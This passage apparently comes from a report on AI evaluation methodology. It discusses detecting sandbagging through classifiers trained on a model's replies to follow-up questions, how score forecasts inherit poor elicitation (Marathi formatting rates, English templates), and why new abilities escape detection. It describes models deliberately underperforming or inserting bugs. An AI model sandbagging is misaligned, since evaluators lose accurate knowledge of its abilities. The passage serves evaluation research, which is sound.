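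A model's replies to follow-up questions may provide more evidence. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) recorded the probabilities of a model's replies to questions asked after it had given an answer. A simple classifier trained on these probabilities could predict whether the original answers were correct. It could also distinguish a normal copy of a model from one instructed to answer wrongly or put bugs into code. The researchers knew which copy had these instructions, so they could train the classifier on examples of both. An evaluator who only suspects sandbagging doesn't have such examples, and a model that had learned during training to hold back might reply differently from one instructed to do so.

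### Faults that the forecast inherits

A forecast can reveal poor elicitation only if the scores behind it came from better elicitation. If evaluators tested every earlier system with a prompt that lowered its score by 15 points, the forecast for the next system will be about 15 points too low. If the prompt also lowers that system's score by 15 points, the score will match the forecast and evaluators will have no reason to look closer.

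The multilingual study may contain a fault of this kind. On average, the models gave their answers in the required notation 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. The statistical model treats the resulting low scores as part of Marathi's difficulty, so a new model could lose a fifth of its Marathi score to formatting and still match its forecast exactly.

Pilot results can hide a fault in the same way. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added results from ten templates in the language they were predicting, the average error fell from 5.98 to 4.19 points. This extra accuracy makes the forecast less useful for testing elicitation. Ten English templates would have pulled the forecast for Apertus-70B down towards 23% and shrunk the gap that made the result stand out. An evaluator looking for hidden ability should leave all results from the suspect test out of the forecast.

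A new ability is even harder to find, because no earlier system has scores that reflect it. If every past system scored close to zero on a task, the forecast for the next one will also be close to zero, and a low score caused by a bad prompt will seem to confirm it. The evaluator would have to try several ways of eliciting the ability even though the score matched the forecast.
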